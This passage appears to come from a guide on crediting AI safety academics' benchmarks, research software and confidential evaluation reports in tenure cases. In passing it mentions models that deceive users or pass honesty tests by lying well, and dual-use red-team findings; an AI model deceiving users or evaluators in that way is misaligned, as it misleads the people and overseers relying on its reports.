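For an assistant professor releasing a dataset, a paper is nearly always worth the extra work. Without one, the dossier contains an output that no referee has checked, and the university's rules probably don't mention data. The delay is moderate. In 2026, NeurIPS took about four and a half months to review papers, from the full-paper deadline on 6 May to notification on 24 September. Releasing the data alone is quicker and may be all that users need, but it makes more sense for updates to a benchmark that already has a paper.

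#### Venue

NeurIPS tells authors to choose a track according to their paper's main contribution. Its FAQ gives the example of a study that tests language models on legal tasks. The paper could go to Evaluations and Datasets if its main contribution is the test and what it reveals about the models, or to the main track if the findings mainly support a new model adapted to law. Authors can't submit to both tracks or switch later, so they should decide before submitting which contribution they want the referees, and eventually the tenure committee, to judge.

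Journals are another option, especially at a university that expects journal papers. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* accepts papers throughout the year, and authors may later get to present them at NeurIPS. NeurIPS (2026) announced 88 papers for its 2026 journal track, 64 of them from that journal. Dataset journals also exist, but Vanschoren and Yeung noted that they tend to focus more on the data than on its connection to machine learning.

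The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) may have more suitable referees for a benchmark about discrimination or accountability. FAccT (2026) reports a record 985 full submissions, up from 812 the year before, and a new option to revise and resubmit. That option could matter to someone close to the tenure decision because it lets them fix a paper without starting again.

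#### Persistent identifier and maintenance

Links to data often break when a student leaves or a laboratory moves its website. A persistent identifier, such as a DOI, keeps pointing to the data after a move, as long as someone updates the record. It also helps databases count citations. If the benchmark will change, giving each major version its own identifier lets readers tell which version the referees saw and which one a published score refers to.

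The NeurIPS organisers have made authors responsible for maintenance since 2021, but many authors neglected it. According to Vanschoren, quite a few of the track's datasets and benchmarks are no longer accessible. NeurIPS may remove a paper from the proceedings if the authors don't make the data public on time, or if they change the data before publication in a way that invalidates the reviews.

A useful maintenance plan covers who will fix errors, how users can report them, who will take over, and who will pay for hosting. It should last at least until the tenure decision, since letter writers may first open the link to the dataset in year six. Maintenance earns little credit of its own, so an assistant professor should be realistic about the time it takes.

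### Showing that people use it

Publication shows that referees accepted the benchmark, but not that anyone uses it. NeurIPS acknowledges that its datasets and benchmarks track still needs a shared way to assess a dataset's impact, and the track's organisers have suggested asking authors for a section on demonstrated impact. Until there is a standard, candidates have to gather the evidence themselves. Puebla and colleagues recommend a written account of what the work made possible, along with usage figures and a source for each.

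Citations to a dataset or benchmark paper are the easiest evidence to find and the most familiar to committees. But a citation alone doesn't show whether an author ran the benchmark or only mentioned it. Citations also partly reflect what is already popular. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) describes how benchmark datasets coordinate researchers around shared problems, which gives researchers a reason to choose the test their competitors use. Vanschoren's slides add that most of the heavily used datasets come from the best-funded institutions. A candidate elsewhere may therefore have fewer citations for equally good work.

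Candidates can make a benchmark's citation count more informative by sampling the citing papers to estimate how many used the benchmark. Suppose that 200 papers cite it, and the candidate reads 50 of them, chosen at random, and finds that 15 ran the benchmark. That 30% rate suggests that about 60 of the 200 papers used it, with a plausible range of roughly 40 to 80. This estimate is smaller than the citation count but much more useful to someone deciding whether the work has mattered.

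**Data citations** refer to the dataset itself. DataCite, which registers DOIs for research data, counts them across repositories. It is also building the Data Citation Corpus, which combines citations recorded with DOIs and mentions found by searching the text of millions of articles and preprints. Many authors only name a benchmark or cite the paper about it, so the totals are probably too low, and a low count is weak evidence that a dataset went unnoticed. A high count is good evidence that people noticed the data, but they may have used it for something its makers never intended.

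**Download counts** can include researchers who never publish, but raw counts are unreliable because automated programs also fetch files. Puebla and colleagues recommend counts that follow the COUNTER Code of Practice for Research Data, which removes traffic from bots and web crawlers and counts rapid repeated clicks only once. Candidates should check whether their hosting platform follows the code, and say so if it doesn't. Even a clean count doesn't show whether anyone opened the file, how many people used it, or for how long.

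**System cards** are reports in which AI developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. If several developers report results on a benchmark in their system cards, they evidently found it worth running. For an AI safety academic, this may be the most persuasive evidence of influence outside the university. But developers choose which results to publish, may favour tests that make their models look good, and sometimes change the instructions or the scoring. Including a result in a system card also doesn't show that the result affected the decision to release the model. If the card or another public document describes such an effect, the candidate should quote it.

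### Whether it measures the right thing

A widely used benchmark can still be invalid, meaning that its scores do not support the conclusions people draw from them. Researchers may keep using such a benchmark simply because everyone else does.

Wrong labels in test data can make model comparisons unreliable. Vanschoren's 2025 slides report that around 3% of labels are wrong in many datasets, and 6% in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. In one example, a modest change in the share of wrong labels put a smaller network ahead of a larger one. However, the slides also describe ImageNot, a dataset with the same size and number of categories as ImageNet but completely different images and noisier labels. Models scored lower on ImageNot, but their ranking stayed the same. Systematic biases may therefore do more harm than scattered errors, at least for ranking models.

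That is only partly reassuring for AI safety, because evaluations there often test whether a model is above or below some level of danger. A correct ranking of models can't show that if all the scores are too low. If 6% of the answers in a test's answer key are wrong, a perfect model would score about 94%, and a developer might mistake the missing 6 points for a remaining weakness.

The larger problem, according to the slides, is that researchers make claims far beyond what a dataset was designed to test. No benchmark measures language understanding in general, for example. A test of honesty that catches only clumsy lies could have the same problem, because a model might get a high score by lying well. More users would only spread the mistaken conclusion further.

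ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), a recent method that Vanschoren also describes, can help check what a benchmark measures. It uses a language model to rate every question from 0 to 5 for the capabilities it requires. If a supposed reasoning test mostly requires factual knowledge, its developers should narrow their claim. Because the ratings depend on a model's judgement, human experts should check at least a sample.

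The 2026 NeurIPS rules should make it easier for a tenure committee to assess a dataset's validity, because authors now have to explain which claims the dataset supports, under what assumptions, and with what limitations. The department can send this explanation to the letter writers and ask whether the evidence supports it. If the paper predates the rules, the candidate can write a similar explanation for the research statement.

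### A two-year benchmark and a six-year clock

Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions across many disciplines, shows how quickly a benchmark can age. Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025). Anthropic reported 74.2% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), for a model that could use tools. Some of the improvement may come from the tools, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

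The score rose by 66.2 percentage points in 22 months, or about 3 points a month. At that rate, it would gain the remaining 25.8 points in less than nine months and reach 100% by the summer of 2027. Progress probably won't be that steady, and any errors in the test's answer key would make a perfect score impossible. Still, within three years of its release, the test might no longer distinguish well between the best models.

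Suppose an assistant professor started in August 2024 and released a benchmark with the same history in January 2025. The 74.2% score would come in the professor's third year, around the time of the formal written review. The department would put the tenure case forward in the 2029/30 academic year, when the benchmark was about five years old. Some committee members might look up the current results, see every new model scoring near the top, and conclude that the test was too easy.

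This would be a mistake, because a benchmark can provide useful measurements before it becomes useless for comparing new models. A score of 8% in January 2025 showed that the best models still failed most of these questions, and later scores showed how that changed.

Saturation also does not prove that a benchmark was influential. Models have improved so broadly that they would probably have saturated many tests that nobody was trying to beat. Scores can also rise because the questions leaked into the training data. If models do much better on a benchmark's public questions than on equally difficult private ones, leakage is a likely explanation.

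A benchmark's value in a tenure case depends on how people used it while it could still distinguish between models. A candidate should record which developers reported results and when, what weaknesses researchers used it to find, and whether anyone built on its design. Recording this is much easier at the time than in year six, when web pages have changed and few people remember which test came first.

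The candidate can also extend the work with a careful study of why the benchmark saturated, which is within the scope of the 2026 NeurIPS track and could become a second refereed paper. The candidate could also build a harder or cleaner version, but it may soon saturate too. Humanity's Last Exam has an official refined version with 1,000 questions, called HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 had already scored 68% on it.

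A six-year tenure clock covers about three 22-month periods. Anyone who plans to earn tenure mainly through benchmarks should therefore expect to produce several, or to develop a method for building them that remains useful after the first set of questions is obsolete. Such a method is also easier to defend as a research contribution.

### One name among nearly a thousand

Humanity's Last Exam also illustrates the problem of shared credit. Its paper lists nearly 1,000 contributors because the organisers offered co-authorship to anyone whose question they accepted. The main version has 2,500 questions, or about two and a half per contributor.

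Ordinary citation counts do not adjust for the number of authors. If a benchmark paper has 1,000 authors and 1,000 citations, each author can list a paper with 1,000 citations. Dividing the citations equally would give each author one, but this is also unfair, because the people who designed the test, ran the models and wrote the paper did far more than someone who supplied a single question.

For most contributors, authorship of the paper shows that they wrote at least one question that passed the organisers' checks. This is respectable evidence of subject expertise, and perhaps of interest in AI evaluation, but it doesn't show that the person designed the benchmark, analysed the results or could lead a similar project. A committee that treats the paper like one with three authors would give most contributors far too much credit, but ignoring it altogether could badly undervalue an organiser.

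The candidate should therefore describe their contribution beside the entry on the CV. "Contributed two chemistry questions" is enough for a small contribution. An organiser could write "designed the review process and led the analysis of model errors", supported by the paper's contribution statement, the project's records or a letter from another organiser. The letter can confirm who did what, but a university like Illinois would give it less weight as an independent judgement of quality.

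Mass authorship can complicate the choice of letter writers, since hundreds of experts in the field may be the candidate's co-authors. Most of them have probably never met the candidate, and treating them all as close collaborators would exclude many qualified people for little reason. The department should ask how its university applies the conflict-of-interest rule to papers with so many authors before it draws up the list.

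## Open-source tools and other research software

Research software is code created during research or for a research purpose. Unlike most benchmarks, it often has no refereed paper about it. A library like TransformerLens can take years to build and maintain, and many of its users may never cite it.

### Why software earns less credit than the work it takes

Researchers who mention software in an article usually just name it in the text. Citation databases count only what is in the reference list, so these mentions don't add to the developers' citation counts. *Best practices in software citation* (Van-Lane, Broekgaarden et al., 2026) collects several estimates of how often software mentions come with a formal citation. In one sample of 90 biology articles, 31–43% did, and larger studies found 16–25%. Of the formal citations, 84–89% pointed to an article rather than the software itself.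 Together, these ranges suggest that only about 2–7% of mentions cite the software directly. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different studies. It is probably too high as a share of actual use, since none of the studies could count software that authors used but never mentioned.

A citation to the article about a tool helps the people who wrote that article. For a tenure candidate among them, it may even be better than a citation to the code, because it raises their citation count. But it gives no credit to people who joined the project later, even if they have since rewritten most of the code.

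Much of the work also isn't programming. *Ten simple rules for PIs to integrate Research Software Engineering* (Allen, Chue Hong and colleagues, 2025) lists project management, documentation, training and user support as part of the job. Little of this leads to a publication. Carlin and Rainer point out in *Tracking research software outputs in the UK* (2025) that maintaining a tool may eventually bring more citations, but a new paper earns far more credit for the same effort.

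Carlin and Rainer also searched the public database in which researchers report the results of grants from UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder. In February 2025 it listed 1,056,247 outcomes, of which 8,988 (0.85%) were software. About a quarter of the software entries had no link, and only 55% had a link that worked when a program tested it. Some websites may have blocked the program, and if every link that failed in a way suggesting this actually worked, the share would rise to about 62%. Even then, a colleague would have no working link to more than a third of the software.

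### What the research-software movement has built

Since about 2010, researchers and librarians in many fields have worked to make software easier to cite. In 2016 a working group of FORCE11, a scholarly communication organisation, published software citation principles. Under these principles, software is a legitimate product of research that deserves credit and should remain accessible. Most of the tools for applying them are free and quick to use.

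Zenodo, a public archive that the physics laboratory CERN supports, stores a copy of each release and gives it its own identifier (a DOI), so later contributors can be listed on the versions they worked on. Another DOI covers the software as a whole. Van-Lane and colleagues also recommend adding to the code a small file, CITATION.cff, that lists the authors, title, version and DOI. GitHub, the most popular site for sharing code, reads the file and shows visitors a ready-made citation.

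Software Heritage, a source code archive started by the French research institute Inria, can identify a single file or even a few lines within it. This helps researchers reproduce a result, but Alliez, Di Cosmo and colleagues (2019), in *Attributing and Referencing (Research) Software*, distinguish that from giving credit. They argue that deciding who deserves credit is much harder than attaching an identifier. Programs that rank contributors by their changes to the code can be badly wrong, since someone who replaces all the tabs with spaces may appear to have rewritten everything. Alliez and colleagues recommend that the team itself write down who did what.

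Software directories help people outside a project find its software. A French catalogue listed more than 1,300 entries by mid-2025 (Barker, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Institutional Policy Pathways for Supporting Research Software*). Germany's Helmholtz Association, a group of large research centres, also runs a directory.

The software paper is probably the most useful invention for a tenure case. The *Journal of Open Source Software* (JOSS) publishes short articles that explain what a program does and why researchers need it. Under its author guide, papers are 250–1,000 words long, and two or more reviewers assess both the paper and the software in a public discussion on GitHub. Accepted papers get a DOI from JOSS. Papers mustn't focus on new research results, so authors can publish their findings elsewhere. Notebooks and pre-trained models are out of scope, which rules out some of what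 AI safety researchers release.

A committee member may think a two-page article is minor work. The candidate can prevent this by explaining that the paper is short by design and linking to its public review.

### Who writes the code and who gets the credit

Brown, Slaughter and Weber (2025), in *Code Contribution and Credit in Science*, linked 138,596 research articles to the GitHub repositories that hold their code. About 94% of the pairs came from Papers with Code, a site that connected machine learning papers to their code, and the rest came from the PLOS journals and two software journals, one of them JOSS. The results therefore mostly describe machine learning and nearby fields, which makes them unusually relevant to AI safety.

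GitHub users often go by nicknames, so the team trained a language model to match accounts to authors. Two people first labelled 2,999 possible matches by hand. On pairs the model had not seen in training, 94% of the matches it proposed were correct, and it found 95% of the true ones. On articles from other sources, those figures were 92% and 87%.

Brown and colleagues limited their analysis of individual articles to 19,900 that had at least one citation, three to eleven authors, and code that nobody changed more than 90 days after publication. This last condition excludes most libraries that people maintain for years, so the article results are mainly about code that researchers wrote for a single paper.

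In 5,694 of these articles (28.6%), at least one person had contributed to the code but did not match any author. The team looked more closely at 200 of these people and judged that 39% were not authors, that the model had missed a match for 30.5%, and that the remaining 30.5% were unclear. If each article had only one unmatched contributor, the true share of articles with an uncredited contributor would be between about 11% and 20%. It is probably a bit higher, since some articles had several.

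Not all of these people deserved authorship. Among those who clearly weren't authors, the median contributor had made only about 3% of the changes recorded in the repository, though a quarter had made more than 10%.

Disputes over whether software developers should be co-authors can become bitter. *On credit attribution and research software* (Sciarra, 2026) gives one party's account of a physics dispute in which a developer of a group's software wanted to be a co-author on a later study. A German research-integrity body supported publishing without him as a co-author, but required the study to acknowledge his contribution. A professor who runs a software project can reduce the risk of a dispute by agreeing on authorship in writing before the work starts.

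Brown and colleagues also found that 69.8% of first authors had contributed code, compared with 9.7% of middle authors and 7.6% of last authors. In many fields the last author is the senior researcher who runs the group. An assistant professor listed last on a paper about a tool may have designed the tool without writing any of its code, so the dossier should describe their contribution.

Articles with more code-writing authors received slightly more citations, about 4.2% more for each additional code-writing author after adjusting for the article's age and number of authors. This overall association was no longer statistically significant after controlling for field, article type or open access.

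#### Coding and the h-index

The study's most striking result is about the h-index, a common measure of citations. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. Brown and colleagues divided 53,681 researchers, each with at least three articles in the data, into four groups by how often they contributed code to their own articles.

They used a generalised linear model with a Gaussian distribution and a log link. In this kind of model, the logarithm of the expected h-index is a sum of terms:

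$$\ln E[h] = \beta_0 + \beta_1 W + \beta_2 S + \beta_3 M + \beta_4 A$$

Here $W$ is the researcher's total number of publications. The variables $S$, $M$ and $A$ equal 1 if the researcher coded for some (less than half), most or all of their articles, respectively, and 0 otherwise. A researcher in a group with coefficient $\beta$ has an expected h-index $e^{\beta}$ times that of someone who never codes and has the same number of publications.

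| Contributed code to | Researchers | Coefficient | Expected h-index compared with non-coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of their articles | 25,251 | – | – |
| Less than half | 15,719 | −0.32 | 27% lower |
| At least half, but not all | 8,602 | −0.76 | 53% lower |
| All of them | 4,109 | −0.96 | 62% lower |

If the model predicts an h-index of 20 for someone who never codes, it predicts about 8 for someone who always codes and has the same number of publications.

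This doesn't show that coding lowers anyone's h-index, mainly because the model doesn't control for how long each person has been a researcher. Citations build up over a career, and junior people write most of the code, so some gap would appear even if universities and journals treated software fairly. Controlling for the number of publications removes only part of this effect, because a senior researcher's papers have had more time to collect citations. Causation could also run the other way, with successful researchers giving up coding once they have students to do it.

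A second version of the model, which accounts for each person's usual place in the author list, supports this explanation. Among people who were usually first authors, those who always coded had an expected h-index only about 20% lower than those who never did. Those who coded for most of their articles did not differ significantly from non-coders, and those who coded occasionally had an expected h-index about 17% higher. (These percentages follow from the published coefficients of −0.22 and 0.16; the article's text gives 21.6% and 14.9%.) The gap remained large among usual last authors, at about 45% for those who always coded, but there were only 186 of them.

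A study would have to follow researchers over time and compare coders with non-coders at the same career stage to find out whether software work itself holds people back. Until then, a low h-index is weak evidence against a candidate who builds tools, and committees that use it should at least compare it with the h-indexes of people who finished their doctorates at about the same time.

### Schemes for assessing the software itself

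A committee could also assess the software directly, but few universities tell it how. Barker and colleagues reviewed institutional policies from around the world and found that many cover software under licensing, infrastructure or open science, while few cover it substantively under research assessment. They also caution that some institutions may have useful guidelines without a formal policy, or policies that aren't public. (The University of California, Santa Cruz has reformed how it credits software.)

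Inria has one of the most developed schemes for assessing software. Since 2011, its researchers have rated their own software when they apply for a position or promotion. Evaluators also get a factual description of the software and can download and test it. Alliez and colleagues, several of whom work at Inria, report that juries and outside evaluators find the ratings extremely useful, even though they are coarse and self-reported.

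The table gives Inria's own scores for the compiler of OCaml, a programming language developed there. The last column applies the same scales to the software behind Stanford's HELM benchmark. The HELM scores are illustrative, and someone who knows HELM well could easily disagree by a point.

| Scale | From | To | OCaml | HELM (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | A1: personal prototype | A5: usable by a wide public | A5 | A4 |
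| Originality | SO1: none | SO4: implements a fair number of original ideas | SO3 | SO3 |
| Maturity | SM1: demonstrations work, the rest may not | SM5: certified or formally verified | SM4 | SM3 |
| Evolution and maintenance | EM1: no future plans | EM4: a plan in operation and an organised users' group | EM4 | EM3 |
| Distribution and licensing | SDL1: none | SDL5: packaged by others, for example in a Linux distribution | SDL5 | SDL4 |

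HELM gets A4 for audience because people outside Stanford can run it, though mainly those who work on AI models. Many of its individual tests came from earlier research, so its originality lies more in running many models under the same conditions and measuring several properties at once, which seems worth SO3. It has an open licence and anyone can install it as a standard Python package, so SDL4 is fair for distribution and licensing. The middle scores for maturity and maintenance are the least certain. The team kept adding models and tests after the release, but EM4 for maintenance would also require an organised group of users.

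These scores describe only the software, so Inria also has applicants rate their own contribution to its design, coding, maintenance and management, from 1 (not involved) to 4 (main contributor). These ratings are far more informative than "co-developer" on a CV. A professor who designed an evaluation tool and led the team while students wrote the code might claim 4 for design, 1 for coding, 2 for maintenance and 4 for management.

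The scales have two gaps that matter for AI safety. The audience scale measures who could use the software, so a tool can score well even if nobody has adopted it. The scales also don't separately score whether a tool's results are correct. A polished evaluation tool with a bug in its scoring code might do well on every scale even though it makes dangerous models look safe.

Barker and colleagues also describe schemes at Monash University's Business School, in Australia, and at the Helmholtz Association. The Monash standards propose that the school's assessment committee treat high-quality open-source software as a research output, with guidelines to help staff submit it. The final policy isn't public, so candidates elsewhere can cite it as a precedent but can't copy its details. Helmholtz planned to make software part of its research evaluation and has since begun monitoring a simple software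 indicator. This can encourage centres to record their software, but a count of programs would be little help in judging one person's tool.

The CDUR procedure, which has evaluators consider citation, dissemination, use and research, is more useful for an individual case. Treating use and research separately is sensible because, as the Computing Research Association warned in 1999, a program can have thousands of users without containing a new idea. A program can also contain an important idea that only a few specialists need.

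### Stars, downloads and other counts

Many candidates will want to add numbers to their tenure case. Malviya-Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI*, reviewed 49 works on software metrics and graded the evidence for each kind of measure. Their main complaint is that people confuse a number with the quality they want to measure. The table covers the five counts a tenure committee is most likely to see.

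| Count | What people often take it to show | What the evidence supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub stars | Scientific impact | Visibility and interest; only weakly related to reuse | Users give stars as bookmarks or thanks, and developers can buy them |
| Downloads | Number of users | That people or machines fetched the software | Automated tests, mirror sites and other packages can account for most of them |
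| Dependent packages | Reuse by other developers | Some support, though researchers have studied it less than citations | Indirect dependents inflate the total; a developer could also publish trivial packages that rely on the tool |
| Citations | Scientific value | Good support as a sign of scholarly reuse | They miss uncited use and don't measure maintenance; customs differ by field |
| Commits (recorded changes to the code) | Effort or quality | Activity | A developer can split one change into twenty, or have a program generate them |

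The number of dependent packages is probably the most informative purely technical count, because another developer had to decide to rely on the tool. But ten serious research projects that depend on it are better evidence than a thousand packages that include it only through another package.

For promotion cases, Malviya-Thakur and colleagues recommend combining evidence of credit, reuse and a healthy contributor community with written examples of impact. They advise research leaders to choose three to five measures of different kinds and explain why each is relevant. For an interpretability library, this might mean the number of papers that used it, the number of outside contributors, the projects that depend on it, and a short account of one finding it made possible.

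Their review summarizes existing research and doesn't test the measures itself. The team started from works they already knew and followed citations from there, so the review may have missed some research. But its warnings about stars and downloads agree with those of Barker and colleagues.

### How AI coding changes the evidence

A large program used to be at least a sign of hard work, but a tenure committee can no longer infer years of effort from hundreds of thousands of lines of code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described translating Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the AI model Claude translated it in 11 days with one engineer supervising. Translating a program is easier than writing a new one, because the existing code already shows what the result should do.

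JOSS has had to change its rules for this reason. Under an earlier version of its author guide, submissions had to represent roughly three months of work, and editors were to consider the number of commits and lines of code. They would usually flag submissions under 1,000 lines and reject those under 300 without review. At the pace of the Bun project, an AI could produce 1,000 lines in about half an hour.

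In *Preparing JOSS for a generative AI future*, Smith (2026) announced that the journal would look instead at research impact, design decisions, good open-source practice and the project's history. Developers who worked in private now need at least six months of public development before they submit. Authors can use generative AI, but JOSS requires them to disclose it and keep humans in charge. In *Software Review in the Era of AI* (2026), rOpenSci, which also reviews scientific software, similarly calls on authors to be as open as possible about where and how they used these tools.

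The six-month rule matters to anyone close to a tenure decision. With review time added, an assistant professor who makes a private tool public in the spring of year five probably won't have a JOSS paper by the autumn of year six. The rule could also be a problem for developers of attack tools, who may have good reasons not to build them in public. It does make it harder to pass off a weekend's work as a long project, since AI can't shorten the six months. But meeting it doesn't prove that anyone worked hard, because an AI agent could make small changes every week.

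The other counts are also becoming less reliable. Malviya-Thakur and colleagues expect AI to make it easier to fake activity with generated commits, automatic replies to users and superficial tests. This is a prediction, so a committee shouldn't assume that a busy project is fake. But passing tests are weaker evidence when the same AI may have written both the program and its tests. One remedy is mutation testing, in which developers put errors into the code and see how many the tests catch.

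AI also moves effort from writing code to checking it. At Meta, the number of code changes per developer rose by half in a year and the amount of code in each change more than doubled, so each developer submitted over three times as much code. Academic projects may face the same pressure with far fewer staff. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, note that open-source projects are getting more contributions because code is now so easy to generate. A professor who regularly rejects bad contributions is doing valuable work, but it doesn't raise the project's commit count and may lower it.

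### What still shows scholarship

With code so cheap, the strongest evidence is about design, correctness, upkeep and use by others.

The software's design shows which problem the candidate recognised and how they chose to solve it. Alliez and colleagues point out that a few lines of code can contain a major new approach, and that removing code is often an important contribution. A candidate can keep dated notes on the main design decisions and the alternatives they rejected. For an interpretability library, one decision might be how to let researchers change a model's internal activity without rewriting the model. Because AI can help write such notes, a department might also invite the candidate to present the design and answer questions about it. Someone who made the decisions should be able to explain what would go wrong under a different design.

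Correctness deserves more attention than it usually gets, particularly for safety tools. Allen and colleagues explain that research software is hard to test because nobody may know the right answer in advance. Developers can still test it on cases with known answers. They could run an interpretability tool on a small model built to work in a known way, or have people check an evaluation tool's scores by hand. If experts re-scored 200 randomly chosen answers and disagreed with the tool on 10, that would suggest an error rate of about 5%, with a plausible range of roughly 3% to 9%. An outside team getting the same results with its own code would be even better evidence.

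The candidate can show that the tool is maintained with evidence that it still works with current models, that the team fixes serious errors and tells users which results they affected, and that someone else could take over. A bug report followed by a correction to a published result is good evidence of care, even though it reveals a mistake. The record should include reviewing and user support, and state how much of the work the candidate did.

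Use by others is the hardest of the four to fake, as long as the users are named. Van-Lane and colleagues distinguish between mentioning software, using it, building on it and extending it. A candidate could list three outside groups that rely on the tool, what each used it for, and what they would have had to do without it. The department can then ask one of them for an external letter, if its conflict-of-interest rules allow. A researcher who used the candidate's library to find an error in their own model can give the committee much more information than a star count does.

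## Red-team, evaluation and technical reports

An academic's report on how an AI system behaves can be harder for colleagues to obtain than a benchmark or a software library. It may be a PDF on an organisation's website, a redacted PDF, or a document that only the developer may read. Librarians call reports that organisations issue outside journals and refereed conferences "grey literature". Committees find these reports hard to judge because the cover seldom shows whether anyone outside the organisation checked the contents.

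### How much others can check

Whether a report passes WPI's three tests (work must be public, open to critical appraisal, and in a form that other scholars can use) depends on what the laboratory publishes. Suppose a university laboratory posts a report on how often a model deceives users, along with the test questions, the scoring rules and the model's answers. The report passes all three tests, even without peer review, because a sceptic can rerun the experiment. If the laboratory posts only the scores and a conclusion, the report is public, but critics can check little of it.

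A confidential report to a developer doesn't qualify as scholarship because other researchers can't check it for mistakes or build on it. This holds even if the report led the company to fix a dangerous fault, which could well do more good than most journal articles.

A report with parts withheld could fall anywhere between these, depending on which of its claims rest on the missing parts. An example from outside academia is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that studies advanced AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified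 tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

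An outside expert can still examine part of the argument. Some of the evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny gives METR's estimate that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A critic can argue about which of these is best. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow progress down, so outsiders can't examine that part. Mowshowitz took METR to be hinting that the hidden case was stronger than the public one. That may be right, but a tenure committee shouldn't give credit for hidden evidence because of a hint.

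A professor who worked on a partly redacted report could include the benchmark analysis in the dossier as research, but the hidden analysis would mostly show that a company had trusted them with its data. Redactions can also leave a report's conclusions unaffected, as METR's Lucas Sato explained was the case in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. The candidate should ask for the published report to say so when this is true, because a committee can't tell from the redactions themselves.

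In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues against relying on evaluators' private judgement at all. Cotra says the science of these risks is so young that auditors have no settled methods to apply. This is a strong argument against treating a confidential evaluation like a company's financial audit, where outsiders at least know what the auditor was supposed to do.

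### What gets in the way

Non-disclosure terms can hide the fact that the work took place. METR (2026) has six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why companies want such secrecy: some safety information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. A professor who works under similar terms may have an unexplained gap in their record. Before signing, they should ask for written permission to tell a tenure committee at least the dates, the general subject and their own role.

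Some findings are dual-use, meaning they could help an attacker as much as a defender, so researchers may leave out details even if no contract requires it. Reviewers still need enough information to judge the result, such as how many attempts the team made, how often the model failed, and who confirmed the failures.

Organisations often list themselves as the only author, which makes it hard to credit individuals. METR's suggested citation for the Anthropic assessment, for instance, lists only "METR". A statement of who did what is easiest to get before publication, while the team still remembers and the editor can still add a page.

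Money and access raise doubts about independence. METR takes no funding from AI companies but uses a significant amount of free access to their models. An academic who accepts consulting fees is in a weaker position to claim independence, and even an unpaid one may worry that the company will withdraw access after a bad review. Disclosing the arrangement helps, as does a record of unwelcome findings. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Companies still decide what evaluators see, so a critical report doesn't prove full independence.

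Results also go out of date, often faster than a benchmark's, because many reports cover only one model. The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, stated that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. That figure was also out of date by the end of 2026. As with an old benchmark, a committee should consider whether the method was sound and whether anyone acted on the findings in time.

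### How universities treat secret research

Professors did classified and proprietary research long before AI evaluation existed, and university rules for it are mostly strict. Arizona State University's *Classified Research* (1986), last revised in March 2026, allows classified research on campus only under certain conditions, one of which is that the university will ignore it in decisions about appointments, tenure, promotion and merit pay. The policy covers information that the government has classified, so it would apply to some national-security testing but not to an ordinary confidential report for a company. It also does not apply to restrictions that researchers impose on themselves because of their discipline's professional ethics, which helps someone who has voluntarily held back dangerous details.

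The University of Colorado's *Restricted, Proprietary and Classified Research* (2012) went further by covering work for companies. It defined research as restricted or proprietary if the sponsor could delay publication by more than 180 days. Results that the professor couldn't publish openly did not count in personnel decisions "until and unless" they came out, so a candidate could get credit later, though perhaps too late for tenure. The Boulder campus now also refers to a separate policy on openness in research, so candidates there should check the current wording. In 2006, the University of Kansas excluded projects that professors could not report "in appropriate detail", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Task force working to develop new classified research policy*. This seems a better test, since a report with minor redactions might pass.

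Arizona State and Colorado exempt private consulting from these policies, although Colorado's exemption doesn't cover consulting in university facilities. The exemptions give professors more freedom to consult but don't entitle them to credit for it.

Henrichs (2015), in an email titled *question about confidential research products*, wrote that confidential products should not count toward promotion and tenure at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, because the rules required work to take place in a public forum. They could count in other performance reviews, where the sponsor might tell a supervisor that the professor had delivered satisfactory work on time. The few professors who did classified work were unusually senior, and the university advised even them to do a significant amount of open research so that their peers would have something to review.

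Other universities raise the problem before anyone signs a contract. The University of Louisville's *Classified or Sensitive Research* accepts publication limits only if they won't harm decisions on promotion and tenure. Indiana University's *Restrictions on Publications*, which is no longer in force, had departments consider how they would evaluate the restricted work for tenure, and whether they could leave it out if it was a small enough part of the person's record. An assistant professor whose university has no such policy can still ask the department chair these questions.

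Some military colleges give more credit for confidential work. The U.S. Naval War College (2023), for example, includes classified research in its definition of research and lists government reports among the usual results. But its tenure-track professors still need a significant publication record, such as academic books, refereed articles or equivalent work. Since even a Navy college expects this, a candidate at a civilian university should not plan on earning tenure with confidential reports.

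### What security researchers and engineers do

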